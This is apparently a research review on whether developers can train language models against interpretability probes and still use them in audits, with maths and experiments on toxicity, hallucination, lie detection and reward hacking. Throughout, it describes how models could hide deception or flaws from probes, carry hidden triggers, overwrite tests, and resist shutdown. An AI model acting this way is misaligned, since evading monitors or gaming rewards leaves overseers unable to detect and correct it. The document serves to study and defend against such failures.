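The first is the number of coincidences that the explanation includes but doesn't explain. The second is how unlikely the behaviour still seems given the explanation.

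ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its two halves use the same inputs and feed into a final OR gate, and the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
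|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which is why the first observation saves so much. The second saves almost nothing by itself, but together with the third it shows that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, and either a statement or its negation is always true. In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect that in general.

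ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) uses this method to define full understanding. Someone fully understands a model if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. In an audit, a full explanation therefore also has to account for the selection. If a developer picks the cleanest of 1,000 models, that choice adds at most ten bits, and an auditor who ignores them may mistake a result of the search for a feature of the mechanism.

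Heuristic explanations are also more vulnerable to selection than proofs, which are protected by the same worst-case assumption that makes them so weak. In the example with 100 small terms, a heuristic explanation would give a 1 in 3.5 million chance that the answer changes, which is reasonable for a network that nobody has selected. But 22 bits of selection are enough to find a network in which the terms line up. A training process that rewards a flaw and penalises its detection favours such networks, and gradient descent can apply far more than 22 bits.

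An appendix to ARC's *Competing with sampling* discusses a related case, in which a training algorithm tries many random sets of weights until it finds an unlucky one, whose average output is far from what its structure would suggest. A program that monitored the search can report that the weights are unlucky, but it can't give a short explanation that someone else could verify from the weights alone, so the estimator has to rely on the report.

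ARC therefore wants to build the explanation alongside the model, using a second program that tracks every training step. In its formulation, building the explanation should take about as long as training, which would roughly double the computation. The promised accuracy is an average over the random choices made in training. If a developer retrains until a model passes an audit, the program would have to track the whole process, including the discarded models. An explanation that covers only the last training run would miss the selection between runs. ARC also considers a version in which the estimator can verify the information it receives, but this would multiply the computing time by the size of the model, and ARC doesn't expect it to be feasible.

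### Estimates read from the weights

ARC's recent work has a more modest aim than full understanding. It seeks mechanistic estimates, which deduce a network's average output from its weights, that are at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of computation. ARC calls the conjecture that this is always possible the matching sampling principle. If an estimator has time for the equivalent of 1/ε² runs of a network *M*, its squared error should be at most

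$$\varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(M),$$

which is the error one would expect from 1/ε² random samples. A first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the right answer. ARC closed it by requiring accurate answers to questions drawn at random, which the explanation has no room to list.

The potential gain is greatest for rare events. In ARC's illustration, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. An estimator that uses this independence needs about three million samples, while direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸. But training might undermine the independence assumption. If the three conditions came to hold on the same inputs, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

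In May 2026 ARC reported its first clear success, for networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the best versions were more accurate than sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation. They could also estimate some probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with an error below 30%. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), proves that the advantage grows with the width of the network.

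ARC also trained a small network on such estimates instead of sampled data. The result was no better than ordinary training, but it showed that the method works. ARC hopes that developers will eventually train large models this way, because an estimate derived from the weights could reveal a rare, dangerous behaviour that never occurs in the training data. This goes against Mowshowitz's rule, because the developer would deliberately train on the interpretability tool and rely on its accuracy.

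That accuracy doesn't yet extend to trained networks. The algorithm starts from a bell-shaped approximation and tracks the most important departures from it, which are predictable in a random network. In a trained network, other departures can become much more important, and ARC hopes to identify them using a running set of notes updated at every training step. If the notes missed some, training on the estimate could push the flaw into the terms the algorithm ignores, as with any other incomplete signal. ARC has since announced a contest for better estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes, but it too concerns random networks.

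*AlgZoo* shows how far full understanding is from practical use. It contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a 10-parameter network that handles lists of two numbers, ARC's explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits, which plausibly matches the optimisation that produced the network. ARC believes it more or less understands a 32-parameter network, but it has not managed to understand a 432-parameter one despite substantial effort. ARC could describe five of that network's 16 hidden units as tracking various maximums, but most of the others have too many connections for this approach.

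The networks in the compact-proof experiment were almost twenty times larger, so parameter counts alone don't measure the difficulty. Those networks had a simple mechanism and few enough possible inputs to check every one. Language models have neither advantage, and they have billions of parameters. The proofs also established only a lower bound on accuracy, which is a weaker standard than full understanding.

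### What a proof leaves out

Even a perfect proof covers only the property it states. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy on the largest-number task leaves about 790,000 sequences on which the network might do anything. A guarantee of 99.9% would still leave nearly 17,000, more than enough for a hidden trigger. To exclude a rare flaw, the proof has to state that the flaw never occurs, which requires a mathematical definition of the flaw. Researchers can define "outputs the largest number" exactly, but they have no comparable definition of deception. Even a sound proof of a substitute property would only be a proxy for what they care about, and training may produce a model that satisfies the property and still deceives people.

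Hubinger's tech tree suggests getting around this with precursor checking, in which the auditor looks for something simpler that deception requires, such as planning far ahead. A proof that a model can't plan more than a few steps ahead might be easier to state and harder for the model to interfere with. Such a proof helps only if deception does require long-range planning, and Hubinger notes in a footnote that a model with a short horizon might still cooperate with later versions of itself.

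Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some kinds of network can contain hidden behaviours that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect, so better tools won't remove this limit. A sound check can still reject such a network, because it can reject anything it can't certify. But if the check is efficient, it must also almost always reject any harmless network that no efficient inspection can tell apart from the harmful one. An auditor who watched the training would have information that isn't in the weights, and might be able to tell the two apart.

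## The view that a signal can be trained on and kept

Nobody has a full mechanistic account of a large model, so every signal that developers could train on today has gaps. Some researchers think developers can train on such a signal and still use it, or a closely related one, in an audit. They mainly argue that a model will learn to exploit a gap only if that is easier than learning the behaviour the developer wants.

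### The easiest path

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda writes that adding an internal signal to training creates optimization pressure to break it. But gradient descent generally finds the solution that is easiest to reach. If a model can do well on its task only by breaking the signal, the signal has to be very robust. If the task also has a solution that the developer wants, the signal only has to be harder to break than that solution is to learn.

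To put this in symbols, suppose that training on some task could lead to three models, and let *c* be the amount of training it takes to reach each one. Model *B* has a flaw that the signal detects, model *H* has the same flaw in a form the signal misses, and model *G* is sound. If the costs are 1 for *B*, 5 for *H* and 3 for *G*, ordinary training produces *B*. A penalty on the signal rules out *B*, and training then produces the sound model as long as

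$$c_G<c_H.$$

The signal has a gap in this example, but training never reaches it. If the task has no sound solution, as with a programming exercise whose tests no program can pass without cheating, *c_G* is infinite and any signal with a gap will fail. The same probe could therefore survive training on one set of tasks and fail on another, and a developer can't tell which will happen from the probe alone.

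Nanda expects internal signals to work best for steering what a model generalises from its training data. For example, a model trained on examples of one bad habit may learn only that habit or become malicious in general, and both outcomes fit the data. He cites concept ablation, which deletes unwanted directions from the activations during fine-tuning, as a method that seems to work somewhat in such cases.

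*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an April 2026 post on the wider debate, gives some support to Nanda's objection that behaviour is also a proxy. According to the post, developers already train models on a judge's rating of their answers, and today's models are helpful and honest in most contexts. John Wentworth agrees that behaviour is a proxy, but he therefore objects to training on ratings of outputs as well, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. So pointing out that all training uses proxies doesn't settle the dispute, which depends on how *c_G* and *c_H* compare in practice.

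### Whether to refresh the probe

Nanda's concern about refitting a probe during training doesn't apply to a fixed probe, because he thinks developers can probably fit a new probe to the finished model. He concedes that refitting would probably make the training more effective.

The commenter who separated the three outcomes of training on a probe found this inconsistent. Nanda is willing to risk once that training will move the model's representations where no new probe can detect them. If the representations move but a new probe still works, the commenter saw no reason to expect a worse result next time, so refitting the probe and training again should be about as good a bet as before. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on the model's "property of being probeable" and will eventually destroy it.

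The commenter could be right about each refit and Nanda about the whole run if the risk is small each time but accumulates. Suppose each refit carries an independent 1% risk of leaving the model unreadable. Over 10,000 steps with a refit every hundred, the total risk is about 63%. But the risk per refit might be practically zero, for instance if later layers depend on having the property in a simple form for their own computations.

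The same commenter proposed going further and recomputing the probe at every step, with gradients passing through its construction as well. Suppose the probe's direction *w* is the difference between the average activations on deceptive and on honest examples. If the model rotates all its activations by a matrix *R*, the new probe rotates with them, and

$$(Rw)^\top(Rh)=w^\top h.$$

Rotation doesn't change the score, so training doesn't favor it. The model can still lower the score by dropping the deception or by encoding it in a way that no linear probe can read. The commenter doubted that such an encoding would be easy to learn. If it is, this proposal pushes a model more directly to become unreadable than occasional refitting does.

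### Choosing what the model learns

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them to control what a model learns from each training example. Co-founder Tom McGrath describes the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. In his example, a model is trained on many texts in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate.

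To see this in advance, Goodfire breaks the gradient into sparse features. If *g_t* is the gradient with respect to the activations at token *t*, feature *i* receives the score

$$a_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_{i,t}\,(\phi_i^\top g_t),$$

where *T* is the number of tokens, φᵢ is the feature's direction and α its strength. The features with the largest scores include some for arithmetic, some for pirate talk and a few surprises, such as one for encouraging language. A developer, or another AI system with a list of principles, could then choose which changes to keep.

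McGrath writes that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient, the obvious way to do this, fails. The training text is still full of pirate talk, so the model can still lower its loss by learning to produce pirate talk, and it finds another way to represent it. He concludes that developers should avoid "fighting backprop", the algorithm that computes the gradients. Preventative steering, which he cites as an inspiration, is one example of how to avoid this. The developer adds the unwanted trait's direction to the activations during training, so the model can predict the text without changing its weights to supply the trait, and removes the addition afterwards.

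Critics reply that choosing among the parts of a gradient helps only if the developer has found all of them and interpreted them correctly. Otherwise, training pushes the trait into the parts that nobody understands. This objection is strong against deleting directions, because the loss keeps rewarding the trait and any unexplained part of the activations can carry it. It is weaker against preventative steering, because if the added direction supplies everything needed to fit the training text, nothing pushes the trait into the unexplained part. But if the direction captures only some of the trait, training still pushes the model to learn the rest, and the developer may not notice.

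McGrath accepts that a company that trains with interpretability tools needs different ones for its audits. For training, where the tools must run constantly, he suggests ones that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. For testing, he suggests slower ones, including AI agents that investigate a model at length. He adds that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts. If training leads a model to violate that assumption, those tools could all fail together, so he puts more hope in tools flexible enough to read many kinds of representation. Goodfire reports encouraging results from one application of its approach, in which a probe on a frozen copy of the model rewards the model for avoiding hallucinations.

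### Separating what a system believes from what it wants

Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* proposes an alternative that changes the learner. He starts from human compassion. Just believing that a distant friend is suffering makes people feel bad, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside the brain's learned model of the world. Yet this doesn't generally make people lose the ability to understand that a friend is suffering.

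Byrnes explains this by separating beliefs from desires. The belief system represents situations and plans, and it learns from how well its predictions turn out. The desire system learns from reward and gives each plan a score, which in his simplified version is a linear function of the belief system's activations.

Suppose such a system considers deceiving someone. The belief system represents the plan, and a probe on its activations fires, which lowers the reward. The desire system learns to give this plan a lower score. The reward doesn't update the belief system, so the plan's representation stays the same and the probe fires again the next time the plan comes up. In a language model trained in the usual way, the penalty would also change the weights that produce the representation.

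This removes the gradient that would directly undermine the probe, but selection remains. Byrnes added the earlier case of the two deceptive plans in a February 2026 correction to show that reward can spread an unflagged plan that already exists. He still considers the arrangement much less obviously doomed than training a language model on a probe, because reward can't directly build such a plan inside the belief system.

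Desires can also affect beliefs indirectly by changing what the system pays attention to. Byrnes gives the example of people who find their innate reaction to eye contact overwhelming and learn habits of attention that avoid triggering it. They can still work out that somebody is angry, but without the automatic reaction. The equivalent in an AI system would be an accurate belief that no longer triggers the probe.

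It is unclear whether anybody can build this separation into a language model. A commenter suggested applying the updates from an interpretability reward only to the parameters responsible for desires, but added that such parameters may not exist at all, or not in a model that performs competitively.

### From gradients to frozen copies

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a March 2026 forum post by the user williawa, compares these proposals by how much misbehaviour a method removes for each bit of interpretability lost.

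| Route, least favourable first | What the penalty changes directly | How a flaw could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the probe | The activations that the probe reads | The activations move and the behaviour stays |
| Probe score as a reward | How often the model gives each response | Missed responses spread, or the activations drift |
| Reward from a probe on a frozen copy | How often the model gives each response | The model writes text that the probe misreads |
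| Separate beliefs and desires | The scores that plans receive | A missed plan already exists, or attention shifts |

The mathematics of reinforcement learning supports the first two steps of this order. Let *r*(*y*) be the task reward for a response *y*, *s*_θ(*y*) the probe's score on the activations that a model with weights θ has for that response, and λ the size of the penalty. If π_θ(*y*) is the probability that the model gives the response, the gradient of the expected reward is

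$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\lambda s_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y)\big].$$

The first term changes how often the model gives each response. The second changes the activations behind a response without changing its text, which can stop a probe from detecting a flaw. Ordinary reinforcement learning computes only the first term. The activations can still drift as a side effect of training, and if the drift hides a flaw from the probe, flawed responses will get higher rewards. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model instead, drift in the trained model can't affect the reward, because the score depends only on the text.

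Reward models are a precedent for this. Nanda's discussion with commenters includes the observation that these models, which developers have long used to train language models, often amount to a linear probe on a network's last layer, and that nothing very bad seems to have happened to interpretability as a result. But a reward model is usually a separate network that reads the finished text, so the precedent supports training with a frozen copy more than training with a probe on the model itself.

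williawa's argument for using a probe as a reward concerns the early stages of training. Imagine 32 attempts at a task, of which an accurate probe flags 16 for reward hacking, meaning that the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Most of the other 16 will be honest, so rewarding them mainly teaches honesty. If honesty and evasion are about equally easy to learn, honesty should spread much faster.

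Suppose half of a model's attempts are hacks and the probe correctly classifies 95% of both hacks and honest attempts. Then 1 in 20 unflagged attempts is a hack, and the first updates reinforce 19 honest attempts for every hack. Once the flagged hacks are gone, the missed ones compete only with honest attempts. If they have a slight reward advantage of *k* = 1.1, the growth formula used earlier for undetected lies implies that they would match honest attempts in number after about 31 updates. An accurate probe therefore favors honest attempts at first, but that benefit lasts only if evading the probe carries a penalty or training stops early.

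One commenter asked for a stricter comparison. Suppose that, without interpretability training, a share *p_c* of models would be flawed and caught, and a share *p_u* flawed and missed. Ignoring false alarms, a company that discards every model it catches ends up with a flawed model with probability *p_u*/(1 − *p_c*). Training on the signal is worthwhile only if it results in a lower probability than this. williawa replied that the scale is about how training changes a single model that sometimes misbehaves. That reading is fair, but a company deciding whether to release a model still needs the commenter's comparison.

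People also disagree about when to train on a signal. williawa would do it near the beginning, while the model is less capable, because good desires formed then may last. A commenter would save it for the end, once an audit tool has lost most of its value as an independent test.

### How deep the flaw lies

Another argument is that the danger depends on how the flaw fits into the rest of the model's reasoning. It depends on how far the model can disguise the relevant features without damaging that reasoning, which affects *c_H*, the cost of hiding the flaw, and on how strongly training favors those features, which affects *c_G*, the cost of doing without the flaw.

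Training on a signal is most promising when removing a behavior would hurt the model's performance less than hiding it from the signal. Suppose a model habitually praises its users' ideas, and the habit contributes little to its performance. Training can then remove the habit without much loss. If the signal depends on features that the model also needs to judge whether ideas are good, hiding the habit from the signal would make the model worse at its work.

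Avoiding shutdown is much harder to train away. Almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on, so the tendency may return whenever the model gets better at pursuing goals. A linear probe reads one direction in the model's activations, and training can probably change that direction without harming the model's planning. On this argument, training on a signal is safest for shallower flaws, and developers should be most reluctant to do it for flaws that could lead to a catastrophe.

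### Predictions for the four kinds of signal

Advocates of training on internals mostly write about probes, but the easiest-path argument applies to all four kinds of signal. By that argument, a fixed probe should lose its value quickly when gradients pass through it, but a new probe fitted after training should still work. Using the same fixed probe as a reward instead should repair more models and keep the probe more accurate, provided the task has an honest solution that is easy to find. If Nanda is right about refreshing, new probes should gradually stop working on models trained against many successive probes.

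Penalising a sparse feature or deleting it from the gradient should fail in much the same way as backpropagating through a probe, because the behaviour can return in other features or in the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. Methods that use the same dictionary to remove what leads the model to learn the flaw should do better.

Circuit explanations should remain useful for longer than probes under the same optimization pressure. williawa argues that gradient descent can easily rotate one representation but takes a long time to change a large circuit, and the difference should be greatest for circuits that many tasks rely on. This prediction is wrong if retrained models readily produce the same flawed behaviour through other components.

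A full mechanistic account would make *c_H* infinite, because no flawed model could pass, so even training on gradients through the account should be safe. If the account is only nearly full, the view predicts that the signal's survival depends on how hard the remaining gaps are to exploit. Explaining 99% of a model's computation might therefore protect the audit very little if the flaw could easily be put in the last 1%.

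## What happened to probes when models were trained on them

According to the easiest-path argument, a probe will still work after training if learning the wanted behaviour is easier for the model than learning to evade the probe. Researchers have tested this on small language models, with probes for toxicity, hallucination, lying and sycophancy.

Training against a probe can repair the behaviour, defeat only the old probe, or defeat new probes too. A lower probe score is compatible with all three outcomes, so an experiment has to measure the behaviour independently and test both the old probe and a new one.

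### Letting a probe choose between responses

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz trained the small language model Gemma-3-1B. They chose a version without alignment training because the assistant version hardly ever writes anything toxic. They prompted the model to respond to toxic comments from online discussions, and a text-only classifier labelled each response as toxic or not. They trained each probe on 500 responses to predict these labels from the activations at one layer, averaged over the whole response.

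For preference training, Wehner and Fritz had the untrained model write five responses to each of 10,000 comments. They treated the response with the lowest probe score as the better one and the response with the highest as the worse one. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs, to shift probability from the worse responses to the better ones. They did this with one probe, with the average of ten probes, and with the text classifier instead of a probe.

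They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict a given text, here toxic comments. The loss included the probe's estimate of how likely the activations were to be toxic, so gradients passed through the probe into the model's weights.

The table gives the results of both experiments. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random toxic response above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The held-out probes were fitted before training but not used in it. The new probes were fitted to the trained model's activations.

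| Training | Toxic responses | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

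Before preference training, 23% of the model's responses were toxic. DPO on a probe reduced this to 14% or 15%, and both old and new probes continued to work, so the auditor still had a usable signal.

The run that didn't use a probe in training has the lowest AUC in the table, 0.770. If that figure is right, keeping the probes out of training didn't protect them, and training on the model's outputs lowered their AUC more than training on the probes did. That would weaken the case for the rule that developers may train on outputs but never on internals.

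The figure may not be right, though. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and measured toxicity on 100 test comments, so 11% means eleven responses. If the AUCs come from those 100 responses, the standard error of 0.770 is about 0.09. The gap between 0.770 and 0.926 could then easily be due to chance, although the gap between 0.770 and 0.992 is less likely to be.

The labels are also a problem because the same classifier selected that run's training pairs and later labeled responses as toxic or not. Training may have taught the model to write responses that the classifier mislabels. A new probe fitted and tested on those labels would then look worse even if the model represented toxicity exactly as before. For the same reason, the classifier's 11% may be too favorable.

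Wehner and Fritz suggest that the probes kept working because preference training rewards the model for keeping the features that separate good responses from bad ones. A simpler explanation is that nothing rewarded the model for hiding those features. The probe scored the model's responses once, before training began, and from then on the model learned only from text. Changing its activations couldn't lower the loss unless it also changed what the model wrote. This explains why the probes kept working, but not why they worked better than they did after training on the classifier.

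Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that the results don't show whether the model lost its toxic reasoning or still reasons that way, detectably, while writing harmless responses.

### Passing gradients through the probe

Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share of toxic responses from 22% to 38%, or to 35% with the probe penalty. The probe used in training had an AUC of 0.942 with the penalty and 0.974 without it, while new probes reached 0.973. This is a mild case of the second outcome, in which the old probe gets worse but a new one works about as well as before.

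Wehner and Fritz believe that training lowered all the probe's scores but still left toxic responses scoring above harmless ones. AUC depends only on that order, but an audit with a fixed threshold depends on the scores' actual values. Suppose a probe gives a toxic response a probability of 0.9, and training lowers the log-odds of every response by 3. The AUC doesn't change, but the response's probability drops to 0.31, below a threshold of 0.5, so the audit misses it. An auditor can correct this by refitting the threshold if they have labelled examples from the trained model.

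Wehner and Fritz attribute the contrast between the two experiments to the training method, but the tasks differ as well. Under DPO, the model could lower the loss by writing harmless responses. In fine-tuning, it was trained to predict toxic comments, so it could lower the penalty only by predicting them less well or by changing its activations. A fair comparison would pass gradients through the probe on a task that has a harmless solution.

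The harmfulness experiment with fixed probes, whose loss went to zero while the models remained harmful, is a clearer failure of gradient training.

### When a probe penalty has no effect

In reinforcement learning, researchers usually turn the probe's score into a reward without passing gradients through the probe. The effect depends on which tokens the algorithm assigns the reward to. If it assigns a penalty only to the token the model was choosing when the probe fired, the penalty has no effect on average.

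To see why, let *c_t* be the prompt together with everything the model has written before token *t*. The model computes activations from *c_t*, and the probe gives them a score *s*(*c_t*). Only then does the model choose the next token, *y_t*. A policy-gradient algorithm, the standard kind for language models, changes the weights θ in proportion to

$$A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t),$$

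where π_θ is the probability that the model gives the token and *A_t* is the credit the token receives. Positive credit makes the token more likely and negative credit makes it less likely.

Now let the penalty contribute −λ*s*(*c_t*) to the credit for *y_t* and to no other token. Averaged over all the tokens the model might have chosen, its contribution to the update is

$$-\lambda\,s(c_t)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid c_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid c_t)
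=-\lambda\,s(c_t)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid c_t)
=-\lambda\,s(c_t)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The score factors out of the sum because it doesn't depend on which token the model samples. The first equality holds because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

For example, suppose the model can write one of two words, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Raising the first word's logit changes the two log-probabilities at rates of 0.1 and −0.9. If the probe's score is 5 for either word, the penalty's average contribution to the gradient is −5λ(0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9), which is zero. Because the penalty is the same whichever word the model writes, it doesn't train the model to prefer either.

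Reinforcement learning algorithms already subtract a baseline from the reward to make updates less noisy. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, proposes using a probe to compute this baseline. The reward would still come from an exact check of the answer, and the baseline for each attempt would be the average probe score of the other attempts at the same problem. Since the baseline doesn't depend on what the model writes in that attempt, the model gains nothing by influencing the probe. The students wrote the code but report no experiment with it.

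A penalty that cancels on average still adds noise to individual updates. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Optimal Token Baseline* that training on long tasks often collapses when gradient variance explodes, so this noise can matter.

The penalty works if it is credited to the previous token, because *y*_(*t*−1) is part of *c_t* and can change the probe's score. In the example, suppose the probe scores 5 after the first word and 0 after the second. If the penalty is applied to the choice between those words, its average contribution is −λ × 0.9 × 5 × 0.1 = −0.45λ, and the first word becomes less likely. When all the tokens in a response share the total penalty, each token's average update depends only on the scores that come after it. The model then learns to avoid text that leads to a high score.

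Given this result, a probe's survival is informative only if the behaviour also changed. If the algorithm credited each penalty only to the token being chosen, training put no pressure on the probe, so its survival isn't evidence that it is robust. The cancellation doesn't occur in Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning, because the gradient also changes the score directly. It also doesn't occur with DPO or rewards for whole responses, because they give credit to tokens that come before the score.

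### Reading a frozen copy of the model

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to hallucinate less. Goodfire finds this application of its approach encouraging. The model answered questions that call for long, factual responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, checked the claims in those responses, and the researchers trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts.

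Two probes locate the claims in an answer and flag those that are probably false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and two more probes grade the retractions and corrections. The reward combines these grades with the original model's assessment of whether the text is readable and on topic.

During training, the grading probes were applied to a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the reward depended only on that text.

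The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but the trained model on its own produced only 10% fewer. Another 35 percentage points came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which keeps later sentences from building on an earlier mistake. The remaining 13 points came from the corrections themselves, for which the system used the probes to pick the best of 32 attempts. The original model also hallucinated roughly 31% less when it ran within the same system.

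The trained model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from making fewer claims.

Prasad and colleagues tested whether the grading probes still worked by running them on activations from both the trained model and the frozen copy. In each case the probes chose the best of 32 attempts, and Gemini judged the choices. The success rates were essentially the same. This is good evidence that the probes still ranked attempts correctly, although it comes from a single training run. It is weaker evidence that a fixed threshold would still work.

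The two probes that flag hallucinations had an AUC of 0.94 on validation data. When the trained model answered without inserted corrections, the flagging system caught 61% of hallucinations, and 88% of its flags were correct. These figures don't isolate the effect of training, because they also include errors in locating the claims. Also, nobody had trained the model against these two probes.

The experiment shows that it was easier for the model to write better corrections than to write bad ones that the frozen copy's probes misread. Prasad and colleagues interpret it the same way and add that more optimisation might change the result. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the work, makes the stronger claim that changing behaviour "turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment can't show that, because the probes read the frozen copy, so changing the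 model's own representations would not have raised its reward.

In earlier work, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) similarly separated the probe from the trained model. They placed the probe inside the reward model and penalised signs of sycophancy there. Optimising against the adjusted reward made several open models less sycophantic.

Probes are appealing as a source of rewards largely because they are cheap. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for 300 training steps and estimate that having Gemini check every claim would have cost about $344,000. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the labels for a reward probe on a frozen judge model cost about $2.43.

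### How accurate a lie detector has to be

A frozen copy doesn't help if the probe already misses too many bad responses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) measured how accurate a detector has to be. Cundy and Gleave used a data set of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive response, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer one or the other.

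Their set-up imitates a labeller who likes pleasing lies but rejects them when an alarm goes off. The alarm is a linear probe on the original model's activations. A truthful response is worth 1 point, a lie that the probe catches −1, and an undetected lie 2. If the probe catches a share *p* of all lies, a lie chosen at random is worth

$$2(1-p)-p=2-3p$$

points on average. Telling the truth is worth more whenever *p* is above one third.

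But reinforcement learning produced honest models only with much better detectors. When the probe caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies, the trained model lied in more than 85% of its responses. In a run with a probe that caught 95% of lies, the model lied in 8% of its responses. Reinforcement learning probably needs a better detector because a model that tries many responses learns to favour whichever lies earn the most reward. A detector's average accuracy therefore matters less than its accuracy on the kind of lie it misses most often.

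DPO was safer at every realistic level of accuracy, with lies in fewer than 25% of responses. Under the point system, the labels favour an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 5% of the time. A model that simply copied the labels would therefore lie at a rate of

$$0.73(1-p)+0.05p.$$

For a probe that catches 82% of lies, this gives 17%, close to the 15% of responses in which the DPO model lied. The model appears to have learned the errors in the labels without learning to exploit them. This fits Cundy and Gleave's explanation that DPO learns from fixed pairs and doesn't try out its own responses.

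The strength of the KL penalty, β, also mattered. For a model that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from its starting point, the odds of an undetected lie against a truthful response become

$$\frac{p_{\text{lie}}}{p_{\text{truth}}}=\frac{p^{0}_{\text{lie}}}{p^{0}_{\text{truth}}}\;e^{(R_{\text{lie}}-R_{\text{truth}})/\beta},$$

where the superscript 0 marks the starting model and *R* is the reward. Halving β squares the exponential factor, so a moderate change in the penalty can turn an honest model into a dishonest one.

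With a probe that caught about 68% of lies, most responses were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, but deception fell towards zero as β increased. With a probe that caught about 91%, β made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave think this is because the reward model, which was trained on the labels and supplied the reward during training, didn't learn from the few lies the probe missed. They got the higher detection rate by lowering the threshold of the same kind of probe, which also raised false alarms from 0.1% to 1% of truthful responses.

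Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, a strong penalty for moving away from a trusted and honest model, and training methods that don't explore much. They doubt that these conditions will carry over easily to larger models. A more capable reward model might learn from fewer missed lies, so the detector would need to be more accurate, and developers of reasoning models have been using ever smaller penalties.

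The probe still had some use even where training failed. In a run with a detector that caught only 57% of lies, the model ended up lying in 93% of its responses, and nearly all of those lies scored below the threshold used in training. But many still scored well above truthful responses, so an auditor with a lower threshold could have caught them, though with more false alarms.

### When the task gives the model an alternative

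How well a probe holds up also depends on what else the model is rewarded for. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a puzzle that requires combining a few numbers into an equation with a given result. A probe on the model's activations predicted answer correctness with an AUC of 0.98. They then used the probe's score as the only reward. Within 100 steps, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the average score from an exact checker fell from 0.57 to 0.32. The probe had partly learned to detect the style of correct solutions, and the model learned to produce that style without getting the arithmetic right.

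This is weak evidence about probes in general, because it comes from a student project with a very small model. The design also made failure likely, because the probe took its reading at the end of the model's reasoning, before the model wrote the answer. By the policy-gradient result, its score therefore gave no training signal, on average, about which answer to write. When the students multiplied the probe's score by the checker's mark, a wrong answer could get a reward of at most 0.1, and the collapse didn't occur.

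*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* gives similar evidence from a larger model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers built a coding task in which the model could cheat by overwriting the tests, a medical chat that rewarded sycophancy, and a biography task that rewarded invented facts. They used probes and AI judges as monitors during training. Adding easier problems to the coding task could reduce cheating, as the easiest-path argument predicts, because the model then has less to learn to succeed honestly.

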